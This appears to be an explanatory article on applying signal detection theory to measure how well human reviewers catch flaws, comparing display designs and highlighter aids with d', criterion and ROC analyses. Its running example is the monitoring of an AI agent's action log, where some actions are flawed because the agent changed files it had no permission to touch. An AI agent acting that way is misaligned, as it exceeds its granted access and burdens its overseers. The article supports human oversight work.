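# Measuring effective human monitoring throughput with signal detection theory

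## What hits and false alarms reveal about a display

People check the work of automated systems through a display, such as a table of log lines, a dashboard, or a page with the suspect passages in colour. Suppose a team installs a new display and its reviewers then catch more of the flawed items. The increase can be the same size whether they have become better at telling flawed items from sound ones or only more willing to flag items. In the second case, they also flag more of the sound items, and the team could have had the same result by asking them to flag more readily with the old display.

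Signal detection theory is the standard tool for telling these explanations apart. It applies whenever someone has to sort items into two kinds on noisy evidence, and it gives one number for how well they separate the kinds and another for how readily they say yes. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) traces it to radar researchers in the early 1950s. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the psychologist Wilson Tanner then applied the mathematics to psychophysics, the measurement of what the senses can detect, at the University of Michigan, where David Green and John Swets built that work into a general theory, which they set out in an influential 1966 book.

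### Four outcomes and two distributions

An item is either flawed or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it pass, which makes four possible outcomes. Flagging a flawed item is a hit and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection. Two rates are enough to describe all four, because every flawed item that is not a hit is a miss, and every sound item that is not a false alarm is a correct rejection. The usual pair is the hit rate H, the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. (Doctors use other names: as Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, points out, the "sensitivity" of a medical test is its hit rate and its "specificity" is its correct-rejection rate. In signal detection theory "sensitivity" means the ability to tell the two kinds of item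 apart, which depends on both rates.)

A trial that contains only flawed items cannot measure how well reviewers tell flawed items from sound ones. Wixted's (2026) encyclopedia article, *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and calls every one familiar. The person may have an excellent memory, or no memory at all and a habit of saying yes. Wixted calls this design a surprisingly common mistake in the research literature. A vendor who reports only how many planted flaws reviewers caught has made the same mistake.

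The theory assumes that each decision rests on a quantity of evidence, in this case how wrong an item looks to the reviewer. Some flawed items are blatant and some are nearly invisible, and a fair number of sound items look odd for innocent reasons. Plotted on one scale of how wrong they look, the sound items form a bell-shaped curve and the flawed items form another that overlaps it, farther to the right. The reviewer picks a threshold on the scale and flags whatever exceeds it. H is the share of the flawed curve above the threshold, and F is the share of the sound curve above it.

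In this model, errors come from how an item looks at the moment of decision, not from guessing. A missed item, for example, looked sound enough at that moment. Wixted traces this idea to Gustav Fechner's 1860 work on the perception of weight. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms, because lowering it to raise H also raises F.

False alarms make it possible to tell why hits have fallen. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about people who watch for rare targets over long periods. Hits fall both when watchers become worse at telling targets from non-targets and when they only become more cautious, but false alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second.

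Nobody can observe the evidence itself. But if both curves are normal distributions with the same spread, the two rates fix the whole geometry. The tool for this is the z-transform, which turns a proportion into a position: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Excel computes it with the function NORM.S.INV. The two main measures follow from it:

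d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d' (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell flawed items from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the reviewer needs stronger evidence than the midpoint before flagging an item, and a negative c means the reviewer flags on weaker evidence.

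### The old display, step by step

Suppose a log contains 1,000 actions by an AI agent, and 100 of them are flawed, for example because the agent changed files it had no permission to touch. The same arithmetic would apply to X-rays or metal castings. With the old display, the reviewers score 60 hits and 45 false alarms, which leaves 40 misses and 855 correct rejections. A real sample would have some sampling error, but this example treats the shares as long-run rates.

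The hit rate is 60/100 = 0.60, and z(0.60) = 0.253.

The false-alarm rate is 45/900 = 0.05, and z(0.05) = −1.645.

So d' = 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.898, or 1.90 after rounding.

And c = −½(0.253 − 1.645) = 0.696, or 0.70.

If the mean of the sound items is at 0, a 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645, because 5% of a standard normal curve lies above that point. The mean of the flawed items is at 1.898, about a quarter of a standard deviation above the threshold, so 60% of the flawed items exceed it. The midpoint between the two means is 0.949, and c is the threshold's distance to the right of that midpoint, 0.696.

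A third measure, β, describes the same threshold as a likelihood ratio: the height of the flawed curve at the threshold divided by the height of the sound curve there. With the old display those heights are 0.386 and 0.103, so β is about 3.7. An item that only just earns a flag looks the way it does 3.7 times as often among flawed items as among sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a formula that needs only the two rates, ln β = ½[z(F)² − z(H)²]. The difference of squares factors into the two measures above:

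ln β = d' × c

For the old display that is 1.898 × 0.696 = 1.32, and e raised to the power 1.32 is again 3.7.

These formulas assume that the evidence from flawed items and from sound items has the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that a single pair of rates cannot test this assumption, and unequal spreads require a different index. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This can easily happen in a short trial if a careful reviewer raises no false alarms. One common repair, which Wixted uses, replaces a false-alarm rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of sound items. Landy mentions a less biased repair from Hautus (1995), which adds 0.5 to each of the four outcome counts, whatever their values. This repair changes d' for the old display only from 1.90 to 1.89.

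### Two new displays with 74 hits each

Suppose the team tries two replacement displays, B and C, on logs with the same make-up. The reviewers catch 74 flawed actions with each.

| | Old display | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 flawed) | 60 | 74 | 74 |
| False alarms (of 900 sound) | 45 | 95 | 45 |
| Hit rate H | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.050 | 0.106 | 0.050 |
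| Sensitivity d' | 1.90 | 1.89 | 2.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood ratio β | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Threshold from the sound items, −z(F) | 1.645 | 1.251 | 1.645 |

With display C, reviewers are better at telling flawed items from sound ones, and d' rises from 1.90 to 2.29. With display B, d' stays within about 0.01 of its original value, but reviewers flag items on weaker evidence. Counting only the flaws caught would miss this difference and make the two displays look equally good.

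B added little to what reviewers could have achieved with the old display. If d' stays at 1.90 and the threshold is lowered until reviewers catch 74 flaws, the equal-spread model predicts a false-alarm rate of about 0.105, or 94 false alarms. The reviewers who used B raised 95. Telling reviewers to flag more readily would have produced the same result on the old display, without the cost of installing a new one.

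Researchers in other fields have met the same ambiguity. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on hypnosis, which sometimes increases both the number of things people recall and the number of things they "recall" that never happened. It is unclear whether their memory has improved or they have become more willing to report what they are unsure of. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe how radiologists in the 1940s classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they applied different thresholds. Radiologists were later instructed to go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

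However, a display that raises false alarms may have improved sensitivity as well as loosened the threshold. Had the reviewers using B caught 85 flaws with the same 95 false alarms, d' would have been 2.29, the same as with C. They would have become both better at the task and readier to flag. The direction of change in the two rates is a useful first check, but when both rise, one has to calculate d' to tell whether the extra hits exceed what a lower threshold alone would have produced.

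### Why c fell under display C

Display C improved discrimination without loosening the reviewers' threshold. They flagged 5% of the sound items both before and after the change, so their threshold measured from the sound items, −z(F), stayed at 1.645. The drop in the criterion c from 0.70 to 0.50 in the table could be mistaken for a looser threshold, because a lower c is normally read as readier flagging.

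The measure c gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves, so it equals −z(F) − d'/2. When d' rose from 1.898 to 2.288, the flawed curve moved to the right and the midpoint moved from 0.949 to 1.144. The threshold stayed at 1.645, so it was 0.195 closer to the midpoint, which accounts for the whole fall in c. For B, d' and the midpoint hardly moved, but the threshold fell from 1.645 to 1.251, so c fell by about the same amount.

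According to Stanislaw and Todorov, one advantage of c over β is that changes in d' do not affect c. This is true for a reviewer whose threshold stays the same distance from the midpoint as the curves move apart. With display C, such a reviewer would have kept c at 0.70 and caught about 67 flaws with about 30 false alarms. The reviewers in the example caught 74 flaws and still had 45 false alarms. When a display improves, people may keep their threshold fixed relative to the midpoint, the sound items or something else. Which they do is an empirical question that the formula for c cannot answer.

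Readers can also confuse two definitions of c. Landy uses the letter for the threshold measured from the sound items, so his c is −z(F). His worked example has 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one, which gives c = 0.385. The midpoint formula gives c = −0.20 for the same data. Because the signs differ, a reader who mixed up the conventions would take an observer who leans towards yes for one who leans towards no. A study of a display should specify which zero point it uses, or report H and F so that readers can compute both values.

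Even −z(F) cannot show whether the threshold itself moved, because the evidence scale has no fixed origin. The counts would be the same if display C had made the sound items look less suspicious and the reviewers had lowered their threshold by an equal amount. The data do show that the distance between the curves grew and that the share of sound items above the threshold did not change. "The threshold did not move" is shorthand for the second finding, which is the one that matters to a team that has to investigate every false alarm.

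### Percent correct when flaws are rare

Many evaluations report only accuracy, the share of decisions that were right. The old display produces 60 hits and 855 correct rejections in 1,000 decisions, an accuracy of 91.5%. Accuracy is 92.9% for C and, with 74 hits and 805 correct rejections, 87.9% for B. B scores lower than the old display even though its reviewers are just as good at telling flawed from sound and catch 14 more flaws. It also scores lower than a reviewer who flags nothing without reading the log, who would be right 90% of the time.

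B led to fewer correct decisions because most items were sound. With 900 sound items and 100 flawed ones, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate means nine fewer correct decisions, while a one-point rise in the hit rate adds only one. B brought 14 more hits and 50 more false alarms, a net loss of 36 correct decisions in 1,000.

Percent correct can mislead even when signals and non-signals are equally common, and rare signals make the problem worse. Wixted compares two people on a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has 0.98 and 0.50. Both have a d' of 2.0, but they score 84% and 74% correct because the second person says "old" more readily.

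Wixted advises against averaging the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, even though this stops the sound items from swamping the flawed ones. The example supports his advice. The average is 77.5% for the old display, 81.7% for B and 84.5% for C. B now looks clearly better than the old display, although it looked worse on percent correct and the two have the same d'. Both scores depend on the threshold, but they peak at different thresholds. The average is highest when the threshold is at the midpoint (c = 0), so it rose for B, whose threshold moved towards the midpoint, and fell for Wixted's second person, whose threshold started at the midpoint and moved past it.

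Landy shows that an observer makes the fewest errors by flagging only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the number of noise cases divided by the number of signal cases. In this log that is 900/100, so the β that maximizes percent correct is 9. Reviewers who used the old display and followed this rule would raise only about 16 false alarms, but they would catch 42 flaws instead of 60. Their accuracy would still rise from 91.5% to 92.6%, almost level with display C. A manager who rewarded accuracy would therefore encourage reviewers to let 18 more flawed actions through.

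Hardly anyone who monitors a system wants that, because a missed flaw usually does more harm than a needless flag. Landy's full rule allows for this by dividing the 9 by how many times more it is worth to be right about a flawed item than about a sound one. The threshold with the old display, where β is 3.7, therefore suits a team for which a flawed item counts about 2.4 times as much, and the threshold with B, where β is 1.8, suits a team for which it counts about five times as much. So a team may need to flag more readily. The 50 extra false alarms will take reviewers' time, which any figure for effective throughput (items reviewed per hour at stated hit and false-alarm rates) must include. But the team can choose that threshold with the display it already has, so it should not credit display B with the change.

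## Sensitivity when one pair of rates is not enough

The case against display B depends on the equal-spread assumption behind d'. Testing that assumption requires several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same reviewers using the same display, with the pairs differing only in how readily the reviewers flag.

### Tracing the curve

One way to get several pairs of rates is to run the old display several times with different instructions. In one run the reviewers flag only what they are sure is flawed, in another whatever seems more likely flawed than sound, and in a third anything they cannot vouch for. Plotted with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, the resulting points trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows all the pairs of rates that one level of discrimination allows as the criterion moves. The curve runs from the bottom left, where a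 reviewer flags nothing, to the top right, where a reviewer flags everything. For a reviewer who cannot tell flawed from sound, it is the straight diagonal between those corners, and better discrimination bows it towards the top left.

Confidence ratings are cheaper, because they need only one pass. Suppose the reviewers who used the old display had also stated how sure they were about each of the 1,000 actions:

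| Rating | Flawed items | Sound items | H, flagging this row and those above | F, flagging this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely flawed | 44 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.010 |
| Probably flawed | 16 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.050 |
| Probably sound | 9 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.106 |
| Surely sound | 31 | 805 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The flags they raised are the top two rows, which add up to the same 60 hits and 45 false alarms as before. A stricter reviewer would have flagged only the top row, and a more lenient one would also have flagged the "probably sound" items. Flagging everything always gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so that point isn't usable. Four ratings therefore give three usable points, and a scale with k categories gives k − 1.

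Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, point out that using confidence ratings assumes, as signal detection theory does, that a person bases both the decision and the confidence on one scale of evidence. Changing the instructions, the payoffs or the share of targets avoids this assumption because each point on the ROC curve then records real decisions, but every point needs its own run.

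The invented ratings above show a problem with d'. It is about 2.2, 1.9 and 1.7 at the three cuts, although the reviewers, the display and the log don't change. If the spreads were equal, d' would be the same at each cut. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* (2023) applies this check to individual listeners and shows one who meets the equal-spread assumption and another who clearly violates it.

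### The straight line and its slope

The drift in d' has a simple form once both axes are in z-units. Let the sound items have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the flawed items mean μ and standard deviation σ. With the threshold at t, the share of sound items above it gives z(F) = −t, and the share of flawed items above it gives z(H) = (μ − t)/σ. Substituting z(F) for −t leaves

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

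This is a straight line, the z-ROC. Its slope s is 1/σ, the spread of the evidence from sound items divided by the spread of the evidence from flawed ones. When the slope is 1, the spreads are equal and the line runs parallel to the chance line z(H) = z(F), so every point on it gives the same d'. The ratings in the table lie on a line of slope 0.6 through the old display's point, so the evidence from flawed items has 1.67 times the spread of the evidence from sound ones.

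A slope below 1 is expected when targets differ a lot in visibility. Sterchi and colleagues suggest this for airport baggage, where some weapons are much easier to recognise than others. Flawed actions in an agent's log plausibly differ in the same way, since a deleted backup is easier to notice than a permission set slightly too wide. Only data from the log's reviewers could show whether the slope is below 1 there too.

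### d_a, the area under the curve, and A'

With two different spreads there is no longer one standard deviation in which to express the distance between the means. The index d_a uses the root mean square of the two, which in terms of the rates works out as

d_a = √(2/(1+s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

At s = 1, the square root is 1 and d_a equals d'. For the old display at s = 0.6, the square root is 1.213 and the bracket is 0.253 + 0.6 × 1.645 = 1.240, so d_a is 1.50.

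The area under the ROC curve also measures sensitivity, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It is the probability that a randomly drawn flawed item looks more suspicious than a randomly drawn sound one, and for normal distributions it equals the share of a standard normal curve below d_a/√2. The old display's area is 0.86 at s = 0.6 and 0.91 at s = 1. With ratings, an analyst can skip the normal curves, join the observed points with straight lines and measure the area below them. Wixted recommends the area for applied work as a largely model-free measure. But straight lines run below a bowed curve, so this method underestimates the area, and the error grows as the number of points falls. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein also cite their own simulations, in which even this area depended on where people set their criterion.

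Many researchers want an area but have only one point. For them Pollack and Norman proposed A' in 1964:

A' = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)], for H ≥ F

A' depends on assumptions, although it has a reputation for being assumption-free because its formula contains no z and mentions no distribution. Any formula that turns one pair of rates into one number gives the same number to every pair along a curve, and anyone who uses it assumes that people move along that curve when only their criterion changes. For A', the curve is symmetric, so H = 0.60 with F = 0.05 scores the same as H = 0.95 with F = 0.40. Symmetry corresponds to equal spreads, so A' shares the doubtful assumption of d' and adds one about shape. According to Levi and colleagues, the implied distributions are logistic or rectangular depending on how good discrimination is. The difference matters in the running example, where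 the old display and B tie on d', but A' is 0.874 for the old display and 0.892 for B.

### How the verdict on display B depends on s

The table gives d_a for the three displays at four slopes. Values can be compared only within a row, because the unit of measurement changes with the slope.

| Slope s | Old display | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (d_a = d') | 1.90 | 1.89 | 2.29 |
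| 0.8 | 1.73 | 1.82 | 2.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 1.85 |

At s = 0.6, B looks clearly better than the old display. In the table of ratings, lowering the old display's threshold to B's false-alarm rate gives 74 hits, the same as B, if the slope is 1, but only 69 if it is 0.6. Lowering the threshold adds fewer hits when the flawed items are widely spread, so the obvious explanation for B's other five hits is better discrimination. In z-coordinates, the line joining the two displays' points has a slope of 0.99. B is better than the old display if the true slope is below that value and worse if it is above.

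The error can also flatter a display that does nothing. Take the slope-0.6 line through the old display's point and let a reviewer merely become more cautious, so that F falls from 5% to 1%. The line gives z(H) = 1.240 − 0.6 × 2.326 = −0.156, a hit rate of 44%. The reviewer now catches 44 flaws instead of 60 and distinguishes flawed from sound exactly as well as before. But d' is −0.156 + 2.326 = 2.17, up from 1.90. Someone who introduced a new display along with a warning about needless flags could publish that as a gain in sensitivity and would have calculated everything correctly. (A' errs the other way here and drops from 0.874 to 0.852.)

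### Airport screeners told to be stricter with bags

Whether this danger is real depends on the slopes people produce in practice. Sterchi and colleagues tested this with professional airport screeners by changing how readily the screeners rejected bags and checking which sensitivity measures stayed constant.

In their first experiment, 31 certified screeners judged 128 X-ray images of passenger bags. Half the images contained a prohibited item: a gun, a knife, an improvised bomb or something from a mixed group. The screeners knew half of these items from their training software and had never seen the others, so the experiment had an easy and a hard set of targets. In two of the four blocks they worked as they would at a checkpoint. In the other two they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed their rejection rate, and the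 researchers left them out, since the test needed people whose readiness to flag had moved. These are the averages for the remaining 21:

| | Known items, normal | Known items, readier to flag | Novel items, normal | Novel items, readier to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| F | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| d' | 2.25 | 2.01 | 1.63 | 1.27 |
| A' | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
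| d_a at s = 0.6 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Area from ratings | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.799 | 0.793 |

The instruction significantly lowered both d' (p = .041 for known items and .002 for novel ones) and A' (p = .034 and .017). It did not significantly change d_a (p = .714 and .383) or the area from a ten-point confidence scale (p = .322 and .750). The false drop in d' for novel items was 0.36, more than half the real difference of 0.62 between known and novel items under normal instructions. The stable measures all separated known from novel items with large effects, so they were sensitive enough to detect a real difference.

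Besides shifting the criterion, the instruction slowed the screeners down. Correct decisions on harmless bags took 11.2 seconds on average instead of 6.8. Eye tracking showed that the screeners looked at the place where the item was about as often under both instructions (71% and 74% of images for known items, 74% and 73% for novel ones), so the change seems to lie in deciding, not in searching. The researchers add that extra time should improve discrimination if it has any effect, so it cannot explain a fall in d'. If the extra time did help, the point with readier flagging is too high, and the true slope is even lower than the measured slope.

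The experiment's weakness is its small size. A non-significant difference among 21 people does not prove that d_a stayed constant, and the individual slopes were very imprecise. The median slope was 0.53 for known items (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.75) and 0.56 for novel ones (0.00 to 0.83). The value of 0.6 came from earlier baggage experiments.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 124 screeners and another 128 images, none of which was in the training software. Half of the images contained a prohibited item. Nobody received special instructions. The screeners decided on each bag and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which gives ten categories and nine ROC points per person. The researchers excluded two screeners from the analysis, one of them for choosing the highest confidence every time. The other 122 had a mean hit rate of 0.70 and a mean false-alarm rate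 of 0.07. The pooled z-ROC was roughly straight, as d_a requires, and the individual slopes had a mean of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.60) and a median of 0.50. Two quite different methods thus gave about the same slope.

In other tasks the slope is usually nearer to 1. Levi and colleagues put the average for recognition memory at 0.8, with some people at 0.5 and others above 1. In a visual detection experiment that served as a control in *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2021), a study of confidence in perception, the median slope was 0.86. Even for baggage, Sterchi and colleagues mention one study whose results imply a slope above 1 and several compatible with exactly 1, and they warn against assuming 0.5 or 0.6 for every inspection task. They also note that a line with a slope other than 1 must cross the chance line somewhere, and beyond the crossing the reviewer would do worse than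 guessing. For the old display at s = 0.6 this happens only when F exceeds 99.9%, which is harmless. For a very weak reviewer whose line has the same slope but meets the vertical axis at 0.3, it happens once F exceeds 77%. Sterchi and colleagues consider it more reasonable that the slope approaches 1 as discrimination gets poorer, as studies of recognition memory have repeatedly found.

### A larger trial does not help

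Noise may hide a modest error in d' in a small trial, but a larger trial can turn that error into a false finding. Levi and colleagues simulated 1,476 versions of a recognition-memory experiment, each 10,000 times. Every participant had exactly the same evidence in two conditions and only the criteria differed, so a valid measure should produce a significant difference in about 5% of tests. When the spreads were equal, d' met this standard. When they were unequal, its rate of false findings rose with the number of participants and trials. With 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, the rate was 100%, or just under for the smallest shift in criterion. More data makes the estimate of d' more precise but doesn't remove its dependence on the criterion.

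With the slope estimated from each participant's ratings, d_a produced false findings close to 5% of the time for normal distributions of either kind. It did worse with rectangular distributions and when the slope estimates were poor. With 100 participants and only 64 trials per condition, the rate reached about 10%. Levi and colleagues then shifted the criterion of real participants by implying different proportions of old items. Of d_a, d', A' and the plain difference H − F, again only d_a kept to the 5% rate. Their demand that researchers abandon d' fits recognition memory, where the slope is well established, but for reviewers of logs the more defensible lesson is to measure the slope.

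### With only one pair of rates per display

Most reports on a new display give one hit rate (H) and one false-alarm rate (F) for each version. Sterchi and colleagues advise starting with those two numbers and turning to an index only if both have moved in the same direction. Display C needs no index because H rose and F did not change. When F is equal, the term with s cancels out of the difference in d_a, so C has higher sensitivity than the old display at any slope they share.

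Both rates rose with B. In such cases the same researchers recommend calculating d_a twice, at s = 0.5 and at s = 1, which are the likely limits for baggage. If both values give the same ranking, the unknown slope hardly matters. For B the rankings differ, since it ties at s = 1 and leads by 0.24 at s = 0.5. B may therefore have improved discrimination somewhat or not at all, and the four counts are not enough to tell which. The earlier verdict against B holds if the slope is about 1 and is too harsh if the slope is lower. The vendor's count of flaws caught is still a poor measure of discrimination, because even at s = 0.6 a lower threshold explains nine of B's 14 extra hits.

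If the trial design can still be changed, reviewers should rate their confidence. Where ratings are impractical, there are three alternatives. *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* (2024) adds the spread of the signal to the model as a free parameter and works with plain yes/no answers. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) estimates the spreads from how long people take to respond, which review software can log automatically. Wixted suggests a simpler method, which is to show reviewers a flawed and a sound item together and ask which is flawed. That choice doesn't depend on a criterion, so even percent correct will rank two displays properly. However, this method measures only discrimination, not how many flags reviewers would raise at work.

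### When the curves cross

All these comparisons use the same slope for both displays. A new display can also change the slope, for instance by making obvious flaws more obvious while leaving subtle ones as they were. Two z-ROC lines with different slopes always cross, and if they cross within the range of false-alarm rates a team might accept, neither display is better overall.

Suppose ratings showed a slope of 0.6 for the old display and 1 for B. The lines through their points then cross at a false-alarm rate of 5.1%, almost exactly where the old display's reviewers were working. A team that can investigate only 1% of sound actions would catch 44 of the 100 flaws with the old display and 33 with B. A team working at B's own rate of 10.6% would catch 69 with the old display and 74 with B. The area under the curve is 0.86 for the old display and 0.91 for B, so anyone who compared only areas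 would recommend B to both teams. The area averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and hardly any team will work in most of that range. A team choosing between the displays has to decide how many false alarms it can investigate, and then compare the two hit rates at that false-alarm rate.

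## Displays that highlight suspect items

Many displays include an automated detector that checks each item first and colours suspect lines, attaches a risk score or raises an alert, much as mammography software marks suspicious tissue. The resulting flags depend on the detector's output as well as the reviewer's judgement, so the hit and false-alarm rates describe the two together.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories. They treated the automatic monitor and the person as two signal detectors in series, each with noisy evidence about the same process. The automatic monitor decides first, and the person, once alerted, can inspect the data and confirm or overrule its decision.

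### Separate criteria for highlighted items and the rest

An item is more likely to be flawed if it is highlighted and less likely if it is not, so the reviewer should need less further evidence to flag a highlighted item than an unhighlighted one. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) calls this the contingent criterion model and credits it to Robinson and Sorkin (1985).

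Suppose the team adds a highlighter to the old display. It marks 80% of flawed actions and 10% of sound ones. Its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, and the reviewers' own d' stays at 1.90. In the log of 1,000 actions, 170 are highlighted, and 80 of those (47%) are flawed. Of the other 830, 20 (2.4%) are flawed.

The best size for each shift follows from likelihood ratios. A highlight is 0.80/0.10 = 8 times as common on flawed items as on sound ones, so β can drop to an eighth of its old value, from 3.7 to 0.47. For a missing highlight the ratio is 0.20/0.90 = 0.22, so β should rise 4.5-fold, to about 17. Because ln β = d' × c, dividing the logarithm of each ratio by d' gives the change in c:

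Highlighted items: −ln(8)/1.898 = −1.10

Other items: −ln(0.222)/1.898 = +0.79

The criterion therefore moves from 0.70 to −0.40 on highlighted items and to 1.49 on the others. (This is the best response for a team that still weighs misses against false alarms as it did before.) The overall rates are mixtures, for which *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to a later experiment, sets out the general formulas:

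H = 0.80 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.29 = 0.79

F = 0.10 × 0.29 + 0.90 × 0.0074 = 0.036

| | Highlighted | Not highlighted | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed / sound items | 80 / 90 | 20 / 810 | 100 / 900 |
| Hits without the highlighter | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Hits with it | 73 | 6 | 79 |
| False alarms without it | 4.5 | 40.5 | 45 |
| False alarms with it | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Hit rate with it | 91% | 29% | 79% |
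| False-alarm rate with it | 29% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| d' with it | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.60 |

### What the pooled d' leaves out

The pooled d' of 2.60 is higher than display C's 2.29, but the reviewers are no better than before at telling flawed actions from sound ones, because their d' within each column is still 1.90. The whole gain comes from the program's information, so the pooled d' measures the reviewers and the program together.

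The hit rate on flaws that the highlighter missed falls from 60% to 29%, even though reviewers are responding in the best possible way. They catch six fewer of these flaws but 25 more among the highlighted items, and they raise 13 fewer false alarms overall. A team may still not want this tradeoff if the missed flaws are all of one kind, such as a new type of error that the highlighter's developers never saw.

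The pooled d' would hardly change if the reviewers stopped looking at unhighlighted items. They would catch 73 flaws with 26 false alarms, for a d' of 2.50, and would finish much sooner because they would read 170 actions instead of 1,000. An evaluation that recorded only pooled d' and speed would show a large gain in throughput, although no person had checked the other 830 actions. Evaluations therefore have to report H and F separately for highlighted and unhighlighted items.

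Researchers also commonly split results by whether the program was right, and the results of this split are easy to misread. Strickland, Boag, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, report an air traffic control task in which people made fewer errors with a correct aid than with no aid, and more errors with an incorrect one. The two-criterion model predicts this even for reviewers who use the aid perfectly. In the example, the program's correct calls are the 80 highlighted flaws and the 810 unhighlighted sound items, on which H is 91% and F is 0.7%, so d' is 3.79. On its incorrect calls, H and F are both 29% and d' is 0.01. The reviewers' own d' was 1.90 throughout, although the split makes it look as if they stopped thinking whenever the program erred. The split adds the distance between the two criteria to the reviewers' d' when the program is right and subtracts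 it when the program is wrong.

The same arithmetic helps interpret the results of *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025). Its 131 participants sorted images, either real and AI-generated photographs or two types of geometric form, first alone and in a later session with mock AI advice. Average d' rose from 0.95 alone to 1.83 with advice. It was 2.46 when the advice was correct and 0.28 when it was incorrect. Peters and Scharlau consider a person's reliance appropriate if correct advice raises their d' and incorrect advice leaves it about the same. Even the ideal reviewer in the example would not meet this standard.

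If the participants used two criteria, the midpoint of 2.46 and 0.28 estimates their own discrimination at about 1.37, and half the difference estimates the distance between the criteria at about 1.09. In that case, they also became better at the task itself, which may be due to practice, since the advised session always came second and used the same material. Telling participants to stay sceptical of the advice reduced the benefit of correct advice by 0.13 and gave no clear protection against incorrect advice.

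### The ideal benchmark

How good could the team be? If the two detectors are independent and the program passes on its full strength of evidence instead of a yes or no, the best attainable sensitivity is

d'_ideal = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

If the two kinds of evidence are drawn as perpendicular axes, the flawed items lie d'₁ standard deviations from the sound ones along one axis and d'₂ along the other, and the formula gives the distance between them by Pythagoras' theorem. To reach this combined d', the reviewer has to weight each source in proportion to its own d'.

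The highlighter's d' is z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 2.12, so the ideal combined d' is √(1.90² + 2.12²) = 2.85. With a plain highlight at this threshold, the reviewers can reach at most the 2.60 in the table if they weigh errors as before. The other 0.25 is lost when the program reduces its evidence to marked or unmarked. For a yes/no aid whose cutoff best serves the team, the supplement gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar that subtracts 0.3·d'₁·d'₂ under the root, which yields 2.63 here.

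The gain over the better detector alone, from 2.12 to 2.60, is smaller than the gain over the unaided reviewers. According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020), combining a person with a yes/no aid often adds little to what the better of the two could achieve alone. A trial should therefore report the program's own hit and false-alarm rates next to the team's.

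Designers usually set the program's threshold to give it the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the team. The highlighter in the example is most accurate when it marks 51% of flawed and 1.8% of sound actions, which raises its accuracy from 89.0% to 93.5%. But reviewers who then adjust their criteria optimally catch only 72 flaws, with 28 false alarms and a pooled d' of 2.45. The team does better with the less accurate highlighter because reviewers can dismiss many of its false alarms but have difficulty catching flaws that it leaves unmarked.

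### When the program and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption. A program and a person who read the same log lines will often stumble over the same items. If the two kinds of evidence have a correlation of ρ among items of the same status, the ideal becomes

d'_ideal = √[(d'₁² + d'₂² − 2ρd'₁d'₂)/(1 − ρ²)]

With ρ = 0.5, combined sensitivity falls from 2.85 to 2.33, not far above that of the highlighter alone. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the effect of this overlap. Participants watched a system for abnormal states alongside an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. The information available to the person and the alarm was independent, partly shared or fully dependent. As the overlap grew, the sensitivity of the whole system fell. The alarm did not always help more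 than it hurt, especially when the overlap was large. Elvers and Elrif thought the dependent conditions were probably closer to real life.

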